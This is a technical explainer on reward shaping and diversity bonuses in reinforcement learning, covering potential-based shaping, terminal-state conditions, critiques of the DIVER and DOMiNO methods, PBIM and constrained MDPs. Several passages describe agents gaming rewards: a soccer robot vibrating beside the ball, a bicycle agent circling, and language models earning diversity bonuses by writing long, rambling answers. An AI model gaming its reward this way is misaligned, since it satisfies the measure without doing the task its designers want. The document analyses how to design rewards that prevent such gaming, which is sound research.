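Caps and decay schedules limit how large a bonus can get. Potential-based shaping instead makes the bonuses cancel along a trajectory. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 to stop extra rewards from unintentionally changing the task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe two examples of this problem from that period. A soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding agent that earned reward for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived.

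The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the bicycle earns 1 for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away, so it gains nothing by riding in a circle. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whichever potential the designer picks. This property is called policy invariance. It holds for any weight λ, because λΦ is also a potential.

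The proof depends on a telescoping sum. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the bonuses are summed, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. With γ = 1 and successive potentials of 0, 3, 5 and 2, the bonuses are 3, 2 and −3. They add up to 2, which is the last potential minus the first.

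The starting state does not depend on the policy, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Shaping also changes Q*(s, a), the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). This changes the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

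### Episodes that end

A robot's trial ends at a time limit, and a language model's response ends at its last token. In such cases the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ does not vanish, and it depends on the final state, which the agent's actions affect.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two final states. The first has no task reward and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts in a state with potential 0, so it receives 1,000γ for going to the first and 100 + 10γ for going to the second. It therefore prefers the state with no task reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

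Grześ had earlier suggested paying no shaping reward on the final transition. He points out that this only moves the problem back a step, because the states just before the end can differ in potential in the same way. Setting the potential of the terminal state to zero solves the problem. The final transition then pays −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the agent's accumulated potential. In the counterexample, the two totals become 0 and 100, the correct values.

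The potential counts as zero wherever an episode ends, whatever the state. If a time limit stops one episode halfway down a corridor, the potential of that square is zero for that episode, but the square can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ adds that his analysis covers potentials that change during training. This matters for diversity because a response's diversity score changes whenever the other responses do. A diversity score can therefore serve as a potential, as long as it is set to zero when the episode ends.

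### DIVER and its last term

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* applies potential-based shaping to language models that learn mathematics. Its method, DIVER, treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state. The potential d measures how much that text differs from the other responses in the group. One version of d averages one minus the BLEU score over the other responses, where BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share. Another is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

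DIVER notes that adding diversity directly to the task reward can change the optimal policy. It instead adds the discounted change in d to the reward at each token, and its Theorem 1 states that the optimal policies stay the same for any constant λ.

The trouble comes when the team adds up these payments. Over a response o of T tokens they come to

$$\gamma^{T}d(o)-d(\text{prompt})=\gamma^{T}d(o)$$

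because the prompt alone has a diversity of zero. The team presents this as a convenience, since the program never has to score an unfinished response. But the remaining term is the one that Grześ's condition removes. Without discounting, it is simply the diversity of the finished response, and the total reward is the task reward plus λ times diversity. That is the direct addition the team wanted to avoid.

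With λ = 2 and γ = 1, a correct answer with a diversity of 0.1 scores 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, and a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.8 scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The wrong answer scores higher, so the claim is false for this reward.

The proof in the paper's appendix follows the argument of 1999. It begins with the Bellman equation, by which the best return after an action is the immediate reward R plus γ times the best return from the next state. Subtracting λd(s) from both sides and regrouping gives

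$$Q^*(s,a)-\lambda d(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R+\lambda\left(\gamma d(s')-d(s)\right)+\gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a')-\lambda d(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − λd in place of Q*. It is correct wherever another action follows. No reward follows the last token, so the final term should be zero, but the equation gives −γλd(o). These agree only if the finished response has a potential of zero (or λ or γ is zero). The appendix never requires the finished response to have zero potential, and DIVER's bonus would disappear if it did.

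The theorem can hold if a finished response is treated as a state in which the process stays forever. With γ below 1, the formula then subtracts (1 − γ)λd(o) at every subsequent step, and the discounted sum of these penalties exactly cancels the bonus for the final diversity. DIVER stops at the last token and never applies these penalties, so the theorem does not hold for its reward.

Heavy discounting would make the leftover term harmless only by making the bonus useless. With γ = 0.99 and a response of 1,000 tokens, $\gamma^T$ is about 0.00004.

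### What kept DIVER's bonus in check

In its training runs, DIVER also starts λ at 0.1 and lowers it over time, caps the diversity score at 0.65, and gives the bonus only to correct answers. Correct answers therefore score between 1 and 1.065 and wrong ones score 0, so the bonus cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

The team tested the last of these protections by comparing four rules: a bonus for correct responses only, for wrong responses only, for all responses, and for all responses with a penalty on length. Giving the bonus to wrong responses or to all responses severely lowered test accuracy, and responses became much longer. The length penalty limited the increase in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the rule that limited the bonus to correct responses avoided the problem. The paper shows these results as training curves without final accuracies or lengths,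 so the size of the damage is hard to judge.

A model can easily earn this bonus by writing long responses. A rambling answer contains many word sequences that appear in no other response, which lowers its BLEU overlap with the others. It can also include formulas that no other response uses.

The rule that gives the bonus to all responses is closest to Theorem 1, and it failed. This failure does not by itself refute the theorem, which is about optimal policies, because training may have missed the optimum. Domination by the bonus may not fully explain the failure. If the comparison used the same λ and cap as the main runs, the cap would limit the loss at the optimum to 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the training problems. A larger loss would suggest that GRPO contributed by cancelling λ when every answer to a prompt is wrong. The team did not test this explanation.

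With the gate in place, test scores changed little across values of λ, and even fairly large values lowered them only slightly. This is good evidence for the gate, since a correct answer scores at least 1 and a wrong one 0 at any λ, but it is not evidence for the theorem.

The protected version did improve on its main baseline, a variant of GRPO that lets each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further than usual. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.7 to 43.1, and the average over three tests outside mathematics from 55.2 to 58.8. On four other models, the gain in mathematics was 1.3 to 1.7 points.

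DIVER's benefit varied across benchmarks. On AIME 2025, DIVER and the baseline both solved 16.4 per cent of problems on a single try. With 32 tries per problem, DIVER solved 48.9 per cent and the baseline 42.2 per cent, a difference of about two problems out of thirty.

DIVER's responses were less diverse than the baseline's by both of DIVER's own measures: textual diversity (0.702 against 0.805) and the share of unshared formulas (0.477 against 0.575). So DIVER did not beat this baseline by producing more variety. The DIVER paper describes the baseline's exploration as wide but unproductive, and a bonus restricted to correct answers may have favoured more useful variety. The other two baselines were less diverse and less accurate than DIVER, so the comparison does not show that diversity is unhelpful.

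### A sound proof for a different reward

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, do include the missing condition. They train models on questions whose answers can depend on who is asked, such as survey questions on which Belgians and French people differ. The model first learns to reason from several perspectives in one response. GRPO then trains it on the reward

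$$R=\delta R_{\text{acc}}+(1-\delta)R_{\text{div}}$$

with $R_{\text{acc}}$ for accuracy, $R_{\text{div}}$ for diversity and δ between 0 and 1.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues define the diversity reward as the discounted change in a potential Φ and set the potential of the finished response to zero. The diversity rewards for a response then add up to −(1 − δ)Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. This total is the same for every response to that prompt, so their proof that the optimal policies do not change is correct for the reward defined this way.

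The reward used in training is instead the average of eight measures of the finished text, including the variety of its vocabulary, the patterns of its sentences and the number of distinct word sequences. The invariance proof does not apply to this score, because it does not fall to zero at the end and it differs between responses to the same prompt. If two answers are equally correct, the one with more varied wording gets a higher reward.

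The next part of the same appendix depends on this difference between responses. If every response in a group is equally accurate, GRPO has no learning signal, and Wang and colleagues argue that the diversity reward restores one. Their derivation requires the diversity reward to vary within the group, but under the invariance proof its total is the same for every response, so no single reward can satisfy both arguments.

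Adding the diversity reward to GRPO still raised accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons across four models and six datasets. In the other two, both with the smallest model, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on an ethics dataset and 2.5 on a test of common sense. These results are better than DIVER's ablation would suggest for a bonus that also goes to wrong answers. Average response length fell from 850 to 658 words.

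One likely reason is that the diversity score is adjusted for length, so a longer answer does not automatically earn more. The score also measures variety within a single response, so a model that gave the same richly worded answer every time would still score well. It is therefore not quite a diversity bonus in the sense used so far. Even so, the model gave a wider range of opinions after training with this score, averaging 2.07 distinct answers per survey question against 1.73 with GRPO alone.

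### What invariance rules out

The two arguments in that appendix conflict because an invariant bonus adds the same amount to every complete response to a prompt, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average reward. If GRPO gives each response a single total score, as in both of these papers, an invariant bonus has no effect on training. A bonus that affects training must differ between responses, and then it can change which response is best.

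Algorithms that learn from the reward at each step can still benefit, because shaping gives them information earlier. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the best achievable return from each state as the potential, when the designer knows it. After shaping, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent can tell them apart without waiting for a distant reward. Forbes and colleagues recount that this potential sped up learning in a grid world.

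Once the agent has learned the task, an invariant bonus gives it no reason to stay diverse. Policies with equal task reward remain equally good, and a policy that gives up a little task reward for much more variety still ranks lower. In the forest example, the bonus might help an agent find the shortest path sooner but would never make the longer path worth learning. For story ideas, ten different good stories would earn no more in total than ten copies of one of them.

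A designer who wants variety in the finished system therefore has to change the optimum, even if only by breaking ties between equally good policies. The designer then needs another way to limit how much task reward is lost to diversity. DIVER's gated bonus changes the optimum by favouring unusual answers among the correct ones.

A designer who wants diversity only as an aid to learning can also leave the reward alone and change which responses the model trains on. In a preliminary experiment, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (DIVER) sampled twice as many responses as needed, then used the task reward alone to train one model on the most diverse half and another on the least diverse half. The first model scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other tests. The paper uses this result to argue for a bonus, but the result supports selecting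 responses at least as well. The experiment compares only the two extremes, so it does not show whether choosing diverse responses beats choosing at random. Selection also affects what the model learns, and the 1999 theorem gives no guarantee about that effect.

### Taking a novelty bonus back at the end

Most designers want novelty bonuses only for exploration, so it makes sense to design them to leave the best policy unchanged. But these bonuses depend on the agent's history, while the original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the current state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any single-step reward into potential-based form. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this method preserves optimality only for the first action of a trajectory, so later actions may be worse than optimal.

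Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simpler conversion, which they call PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses $F_0, F_1, \dots$ as usual until the last step, when it receives

$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

in place of a bonus. This charge takes back everything paid so far. The powers of γ increase each earlier payment to make up for the discount on the late charge, and the discounted total is zero.

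The agent cannot gain by collecting more bonuses, because each one adds a deduction of equal discounted value. At any step, the only net effect left is the deduction for bonuses already received, which no later action can change. The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on the agent's future actions, which holds for visit counts and for the RND bonus from the Atari comparison. It would also hold for a frozen discriminator reward, but the method would then remove the incentive to learn recognisable skills, because every skill would end the episode with a total bonus of zero whether or not the discriminator could recognise it.

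The penalty at the end of an episode can be much larger than the task reward. In the earlier example of a 200-step episode with a bonus of 0.02 per step and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 12.8, while the task reward at the end is 1. An agent that has not yet learned what causes the penalty may learn to avoid the states near the end of an episode, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore add a normalised version, which subtracts the running average of the bonus from each bonus. The adjusted bonuses then average about zero, and so does the final penalty.

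They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The bonus is α/n(s), where n(s) counts visits to state s within the current episode, so it does not fade over training. This bonus can make waiting worthwhile. Under the condition in the paper's appendix, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent that has just reached a new square gains 0.0125 by staying one more step and loses 0.005 through the delay. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it would gain 0.0025 and lose 0.01.

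The table gives how many million training steps each agent took to reach the goal reliably, followed by its average episode length after that. If an agent never became reliable, the length is its average at the end of training.

| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised PBIM | 1.67; 36.4 steps | 1.67; 51.8 steps | 1.26; 51.2 steps |
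| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 steps | 2.88; 60.5 steps | 6.07; 62.0 steps |
| PBIM without normalisation | 2.29; 37.1 steps | never; 635.9 steps | never; 634.7 steps |
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 steps | never; 634.8 steps | never; 634.8 steps |

In the two settings with larger bonuses, agents trained with normalised PBIM learned much faster than those given the ordinary bonus, and their episodes were about ten steps shorter. This fits the prediction that the ordinary bonus would make the agent take longer than necessary to finish. At γ = 0.995, a ten-step delay reduces the discounted task return by roughly 5 per cent. With the smallest bonus, normalised PBIM learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary bonus. The agent with no bonus ended up with the shortest episodes of all.

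PBIM without normalisation has the same guarantee as the normalised version, but in two of the three settings it did no better than training without a bonus. Policy invariance means that the bonus does not change which policy is best, but it does not guarantee that training will find that policy. Forbes and colleagues count it as an advantage that the late penalty is hard to learn, because the bonus guides exploration only until the agent discovers that it adds nothing overall. They suggest that in the easiest setting the agent may have discovered this too soon.

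These results call for some caution because the figures appear to come from one training run per method and setting, and the significance tests compare measurements within those runs. The settings also change α and γ together, so readers cannot separate the effect of a larger bonus from that of weaker discounting.

A second experiment tested a deliberately unhelpful bonus, with ten runs per method. The agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and gaining 100 at the goal. Forbes and colleagues scaled up an RND bonus and slowed the learning of the network behind it so that the bonus would not fade. Agents with the ordinary bonus or with PBIM without normalisation failed to reach the goal. Normalised PBIM removed the harm in this case, matching the average task return of agents with no bonus. It gave no advantage, but little more could be expected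 with an unhelpful bonus.

Exploration was difficult on a longer cliff, a grid of 4 by 50 squares. After 10,000 episodes, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more than agents with no bonus, while agents with the ordinary RND bonus did not. But none of the agents settled on a stable route, and their average returns stayed below −100, so most episodes still ended with a fall. In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues extend PBIM to a family of methods that includes every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies. They report that some of these methods outperform both PBIM and the ordinary bonus in the environments they tried.

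## Putting a floor under the task reward with a Lagrange multiplier

A designer who wants variety in the finished system can decide in advance how much task return she will give up for it. Instead of choosing a mixing weight, she asks for the most diverse policy that still earns, say, 90 per cent of the best task return. With $J_T^*$ for the best task return that any policy can achieve, the problem is

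$$\max_{\pi}\;J_D(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_T(\pi)\ge\alpha J_T^*$$

Here α is the optimality ratio, 0.9 in this case, and $\alpha J_T^*$ is the task-reward floor.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal name for a setting of states, actions and rewards. A constrained MDP adds returns that the policy must keep above stated levels. Szepesvári (2020) argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to state with several objectives. One of his examples is a government that has to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity.

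An optimality ratio is easier to interpret than a mixing weight because it does not depend on the scale of the reward. Dividing every task reward by 10 changes which mixing weights are safe, but the same policies still earn at least 90 per cent of the best return. The ratio requires positive returns, though. If the best policy earns −100, 90 per cent of that is −90, which no policy can reach.

### From a constraint to a reward

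A Lagrange multiplier turns the floor into something that an ordinary training algorithm can maximise. It is a number μ, never negative, that acts as a price on each unit of task return above or below the floor:

$$L(\pi,\mu)=J_D(\pi)+\mu\left[J_T(\pi)-\alpha J_T^*\right]$$

The agent chooses its policy to maximize L, while a separate rule adjusts μ to minimize it. If a policy falls 2 units short of the floor, the bracket is −2, and raising μ lowers L without limit. If a policy is above the floor, L is smallest at μ = 0, which leaves only the diversity return. The policy with the largest L after μ has been set to minimize it is therefore the most diverse policy that meets the floor.

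While μ stays fixed, the term $-\mu\alpha J_T^*$ is the same for every policy, so the agent can ignore it. That leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays

$$r_D+\mu\,r_T$$

After some training, the program adjusts μ. The slope of L with respect to μ is the bracket itself, and a step against that slope gives

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\mu-\eta\left[\hat J_T-\alpha J_T^*\right]\right)$$

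where $\hat J_T$ is the task return in recent episodes and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the policy misses the floor and falls when the policy exceeds it.

Papers put the adjustable weight on different terms, which makes their settings hard to compare. Only the ratio between the two weights affects which policy is best, so every version can be written as a multiplier on the task reward. The last column of the table gives the setting at which policies A and C tie in the three-policy example.

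| Reward per step | Equivalent μ | A and C tie at |
|---|---|---|
| $r_T+\lambda r_D$ | $1/\lambda$ | λ = 1.25 |
| $c\,r_T+(1-c)\,r_D$ | $c/(1-c)$ | c ≈ 0.44 |
| $\sigma(u)\,r_T+(1-\sigma(u))\,r_D$ | $e^{u}$ | u ≈ −0.22 |

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number u to a value between 0 and 1. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) uses this last form. The paper's prose mistakenly describes a falling multiplier as putting more emphasis on the task reward, when in the formula it puts more on diversity.

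### The three policies with a floor of 6

Policies A, B and C earn task returns of 10, 6 and 0 and diversity returns of 0, 3 and 8. If α is 0.6, the floor is 6, and L is 4μ for A, 3 for B and 8 − 6μ for C.

| μ | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The largest value in each row is an upper limit on the diversity return of any policy that meets the floor. Such a policy has a bracket of zero or more, so its diversity return is at most its L, which is at most the largest value in the row. The limit also holds for random mixtures, because a mixture's L is an average of the three. The lowest of these limits is 3.2, at μ = 0.8.

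The mixture described earlier, with A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent, reaches it, earning exactly 6 in task return and 3.2 in diversity. No policy or mixture therefore does better under this floor.

Szepesvári shows that a policy that randomizes its actions within individual states can reproduce the occupancy measure of any mixture, so the agent need not toss a coin at the start of each episode. The policy takes each action with a probability equal to the mixture's visits to that state-action pair divided by its visits to the state. Szepesvári also cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook that an optimal policy with one constraint needs to randomize in at most one state.

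Szepesvári acknowledges that randomisation is hard to defend where people expect accountability, as with self-driving cars. If the designer rules out randomisation, B becomes the best answer. In general, though, ruling it out makes the problem computationally harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is efficient for every large case.

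The update rule reaches the 60/40 solution only as an average over training. Suppose μ starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.02, and the agent finds the best policy for the current μ before each adjustment. It chooses C three times in a row, missing the floor by 6 each time, and μ climbs to 0.86. A is then the best policy and exceeds the floor by 4, so μ drops to 0.78, where the agent chooses C again. From then on μ repeats the cycle 0.86, 0.78, 0.90, 0.82, 0.74, and the agent plays A, C, A, A, C. It plays A three times in five, with average returns of exactly 6 and 3.2, but stopping training at any given moment leaves either A or C.

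### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Training with μ fixed at 0.8 amounts to using a mixing weight of 1.25, at which A, C and every mixture of the two tie. Training could then return any of them, including C, which earns no task reward.

With a floor of 9, the best mixture is 90 per cent A, and with a floor of 3, it is 30 per cent A. The multiplier is 0.8 in both cases, because A and C tie at that value whatever the floor is. The designer's choice of floor therefore can't be recovered from the fixed reward $r_D+0.8\,r_T$.

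Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the right multiplier is enough to solve the constrained problem. His general argument is that once μ is fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. If every solution of the constrained problem has to randomise, that deterministic policy cannot be one of them. With the right multiplier, the true solution maximises the combined reward, but so do other policies that miss the floor or achieve less diversity than the floor allows.

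He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move a third of the time, every strategy gives her the same expected winnings, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. She can avoid being exploited only by also picking each move a third of the time. In the constrained problem, the multiplier acts like Bob. If the agent settles on C, a multiplier that can adjust rises and makes C unattractive, but a fixed one stays the same.

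A fixed multiplier can work if the solution is a single policy at a corner of the hull, as B would be with a diversity return of 3.5. An entropy term in the training algorithm can also break the tie, since it favours mixtures. If that term is small, however, the shares in the mixture depend sharply on μ, so a small error in μ could still move the task reward far from the floor.

Constrained problems also differ from ordinary reinforcement learning in that the best action in a state can depend on where episodes begin. Szepesvári gives an example with two rooms in which only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 under both the main reward and the constrained one. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn 0 under both, or move right and earn 1 under the main reward and −1 under the constrained one. The average constrained reward must not be negative.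 If 80 per cent of episodes start on the left, the agent should move right from there a quarter of the time. If only 60 per cent do, it should move right two-thirds of the time.

For a diversity bonus, this means that good performance from easy starting positions can make up for poor performance from hard ones. Shakerinava et al. (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise find that optimal policies in constrained problems lose many desirable properties they have under a single reward. They also find that optimal policies keep many of those properties when rewards instead have a strict order of priority.

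### DOMiNO, one component at a time

The best-known application of this scheme to diversity is DOMiNO, which Zahavy and colleagues introduced in 2022. It grew out of their 2021 method, Diverse Successive Policies, which trained policies one at a time and trained each new one to differ from those already in the set. DOMiNO trains the whole set together. Every policy has to meet the floor by itself, so policy A's surplus reward could not qualify policy C for the set.

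The diversity reward is the feature-based one described at the start, $\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j)$, where j is the nearest neighbour of policy i. Zahavy and colleagues call it a repulsive force. The program keeps a running estimate of the average features ψ and recomputes the reward as the policies change.

Repulsion alone has no natural stopping point. A policy keeps earning more by moving further away, even after the difference is large enough for any practical use. DOMiNO therefore has a second version, named after the Van der Waals forces between molecules, with a target distance $\ell_0$. If $\ell$ is the current distance to the nearest neighbour, the reward becomes

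$$\left(1-\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j)$$

With a target of 0.5, a policy at distance 0.25 receives 87.5 per cent of the ordinary repulsive reward. At 0.5 it receives none, and beyond 0.5 the reward changes sign and pulls the policy back. Like the cap on total diversity discussed earlier, this method requires a sensible target, but its effect increases gradually.

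Setting the floor requires an estimate of the best task return. DOMiNO gets this estimate by training one policy in the set on the task reward alone, and sets the floor for the others at α times that policy's average reward. If that policy falls short of the best return, the floor will be lower than intended.

Each of the other policies has its own multiplier $u$, which passes through a sigmoid to give the reward $\sigma(u)\,r_T+(1-\sigma(u))\,r_D$, the last form in the conversion table. Without the sigmoid, the multiplier could make the combined reward very large if a policy missed the floor for a long time, as happens early in training when every policy is bad. The sigmoid keeps the combined reward between $r_T$ and $r_D$. Zahavy and colleagues point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward without changes.

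Bounding the multiplier creates a difficulty of its own, because a sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends. At σ = 0.5 its slope is 0.25, and at σ = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so a multiplier that has climbed that high responds to new information about 25 times more slowly. In the 2021 method, Zahavy and colleagues counter this by choosing u to minimise

$$\sigma(u)\left[\hat v-\alpha v^*\right]-a_H H(\sigma(u))$$

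where $\hat v$ is the policy's recent average task reward, $v^*$ is the best one, H is the entropy and $a_H$ is its weight. The entropy is highest at σ = 0.5, so the extra term pulls the multiplier back towards the middle.

The entropy term also moves the point at which the multiplier comes to rest. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

$$\hat v=\alpha v^*-a_H\,u$$

If the policy needs more weight on the task than on diversity, u is positive and the policy settles slightly below the floor. With σ = 0.9, u is about 2.2, so an entropy weight of 0.01 leaves a shortfall of 0.022. That may not matter on a task with an average reward near 1, but a designer who needs 0.9 would have to set the floor a little higher.

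### Different ways to stand

Zahavy and colleagues first tried the approach on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of movement tasks. With α at 0.9, a two-legged walker learned to stand in eight ways, including on both legs, on either leg alone, and with the legs spread. A simulated dog always stood on four legs until a diversity reward was added, when it learned to hold one leg in the air. In the two walker tasks, all but one of the policies met the floor. They argue that their formulation "guarantees" near-optimal policies, but the exception shows that the guarantee applies to an exact solution of the constrained problem, not to the policies that training happens to find.

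That paper judged diversity by looking at the policies, whereas the DOMiNO paper measured it. Its main comparison used walker.stand, which rewards a walker for standing upright, with five seeds (independent training runs that differ in their random numbers). Zahavy and colleagues varied the number of policies in the set and the optimality ratio α, and report that their settings let them control both quality and diversity. They show the full results only as plots, so it is hard to read off exactly how much quality falls as diversity rises. A lower α should allow more diversity, since it enlarges the set of acceptable policies.

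They also trained sets of policies with a range of fixed weights. The results jumped between good task scores with little diversity and poor task scores with much diversity. The gap in the front around policy B would produce this pattern. Another reason is that, under DOMiNO's measure of diversity, the repulsive reward grows as policies move apart.

Suppose a policy's average on one feature is x, between 0 and 1, and its neighbour's average stays at 0. Task return is 1 − x, and diversity is half the squared distance, x²/2. With a mixing weight of 1.9 on diversity, the total is 1 at x = 0, about 0.74 at x = 0.5 and 0.95 at x = 1, so the policy stays at 0. With a weight of 2.1, the total at x = 1 rises to 1.05, so the policy moves there and its task return drops from 1 to 0. No weight makes an intermediate x the best, because the total curves upwards between the ends. With a floor of 0.9 on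 task return, the most diverse policy allowed has x = 0.1, which no fixed weight would select.

The other comparisons were with two methods that switch a reward on or off at the floor. SMERL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds the diversity bonus only while the policy is above the floor. This corresponds to a multiplier μ that is infinite below the floor and $1/c_d$ above it, where $c_d$ is the weight on diversity. Reverse SMERL always rewards diversity and adds the task reward only below the floor, so μ is a constant below the floor and zero above it. It therefore gives a policy no reward for staying comfortably above the floor. DOMiNO's multiplier can settle at a value between these extremes.

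This flexibility helps less when the designer tunes the alternative well. In the appendix, SMERL with $c_d=1$ did about as well as DOMiNO. The evidence therefore favours the multiplier mainly as a way to avoid searching for a weight, and does not show that a well-tuned switch is worse. With DOMiNO, the designer must still choose other settings, including α, the target distance, and how fast the multiplier changes.

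### Changed bodies and surroundings

The adaptation tests most resemble the forest example. Zahavy and colleagues trained sets of policies in the normal environment and then perturbed it. In each perturbed environment, the agent tried its existing policies and kept the one that scored best, without learning a new one.

Under large perturbations, DOMiNO earned 1.5 to 2.0 times the reward of a baseline trained on the task alone. These tests used 20 seeds, more than the walker.stand comparison. They are the best argument for accepting a floor below 100 per cent, but that argument applies only if the designer expects conditions to change and the agent can try several policies before the result counts.

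### Where the theory gives out

The reasoning behind the 60/40 solution does not apply to DOMiNO's diversity, because it assumes a fixed reward, for which the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. In the example with the feature x, a policy that randomly alternates between x = 0 and x = 1, spending a tenth of its time at 1, has an average x of 0.1. Its diversity is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, whereas the time-weighted average of the diversities at 0 and 1 is 0.05. Under a floor of 0.9, the lowest limit on diversity that the Lagrangian gives is also 0.05, ten times what any policy that meets the floor can achieve.

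Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity objective does not give a convex optimisation problem, so a policy can get stuck at a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best one. For example, if its neighbour averages 0.4 on some feature and the policy starts at 0.3, the repulsive reward pushes it down towards 0, where the distance is 0.4, even though the distance at 1 would be 0.6. Their 2021 paper found the same difficulty with discriminator rewards, but adds that the local solutions may all be close to the best one, as often happens in neural network training.

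The Van der Waals version eases the problem somewhat. Its diversity score still curves upwards at shorter distances, but it curves downwards once the distance exceeds about 63 per cent of the target, so an intermediate policy can be a stable optimum there.

Zahavy and colleagues also don't prove that the whole procedure converges, so the evidence that DOMiNO works is experimental. Training updates three things: the policy learns from the current reward, the diversity reward shifts as the average features change, and the multiplier responds to the task return. Theory covers some simpler cases, such as a policy and a multiplier with a fixed diversity reward, but even these can oscillate if the two adjust at unsuitable speeds.

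Independent experiments give more support to DOMiNO's reward floor than to its ability to find diverse policies. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) reimplemented DOMiNO's scheme for two robot tasks. In the first, a robot had to steer a rod through a maze of cylinders without touching them, using ten policies. DOMiNO solved the task but found only a few of the possible routes, so many of the policies did nearly the same thing. In the second, four policies had to push a cube as far as possible from the centre of a table, and some of the pushes overlapped.

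Braun and colleagues blame a lack of exploration. The policies begin with random parameters, and the repulsive reward can only enlarge differences between behaviours the agent has already found. Adding random noise to the actions helped somewhat. Their own method begins with an evolutionary search over whole trajectories, which looks for varied movements that keep the task reward above a similar floor, and then trains the policies partly on the results. This method found almost all the routes through the maze and pushed the cube in four directions. These comparisons come from the designers of a competing method, but they gave DOMiNO the true observations as features to help it perform at its best.

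Braun and colleagues also tested whether the second stage still needed a diversity reward once it had varied data. Policies trained with the diversity reward and the floor were more diverse than those trained on task reward alone, but scored slightly lower on the task. They attribute the lower scores to the slack that α permits.

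## Setting the floor when the best possible score is unknown

Setting a floor at 90 per cent of the best task return requires knowing the best return, which is unknown on most tasks. Suppose the true best is 100 but the designer estimates 60. With a target optimality ratio of α = 0.9, the floor is 0.9 × 60 = 54, so a policy can satisfy the constraint while earning only 54 per cent of the true best. In general, the floor's actual optimality ratio is α times the estimate divided by the true best.

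Overestimating the best possible score harms task reward less than underestimating it. An estimate of 105 sets the floor at 94.5, which leaves a little less room for diversity. Once the estimate passes 111, the floor is above 100 and no policy can reach it. The multiplier then keeps rising until the bonus has almost no influence, so the designer loses diversity but keeps the task reward. An underestimate is also harder to notice, because the policy meets its floor, the multiplier settles, and the training curves look normal.

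DOMiNO estimates the best possible score from a policy trained on the task reward alone, and SMERL estimates it from a reference agent trained beforehand. Either estimate will be far too low on a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where training on the task reward alone finds almost no reward. If the bonus is meant to help exploration, a low floor is useful at first because it lets the agent try things that earn little task reward. The floor has to rise once the agent starts to find task reward, so the estimate must change during training.

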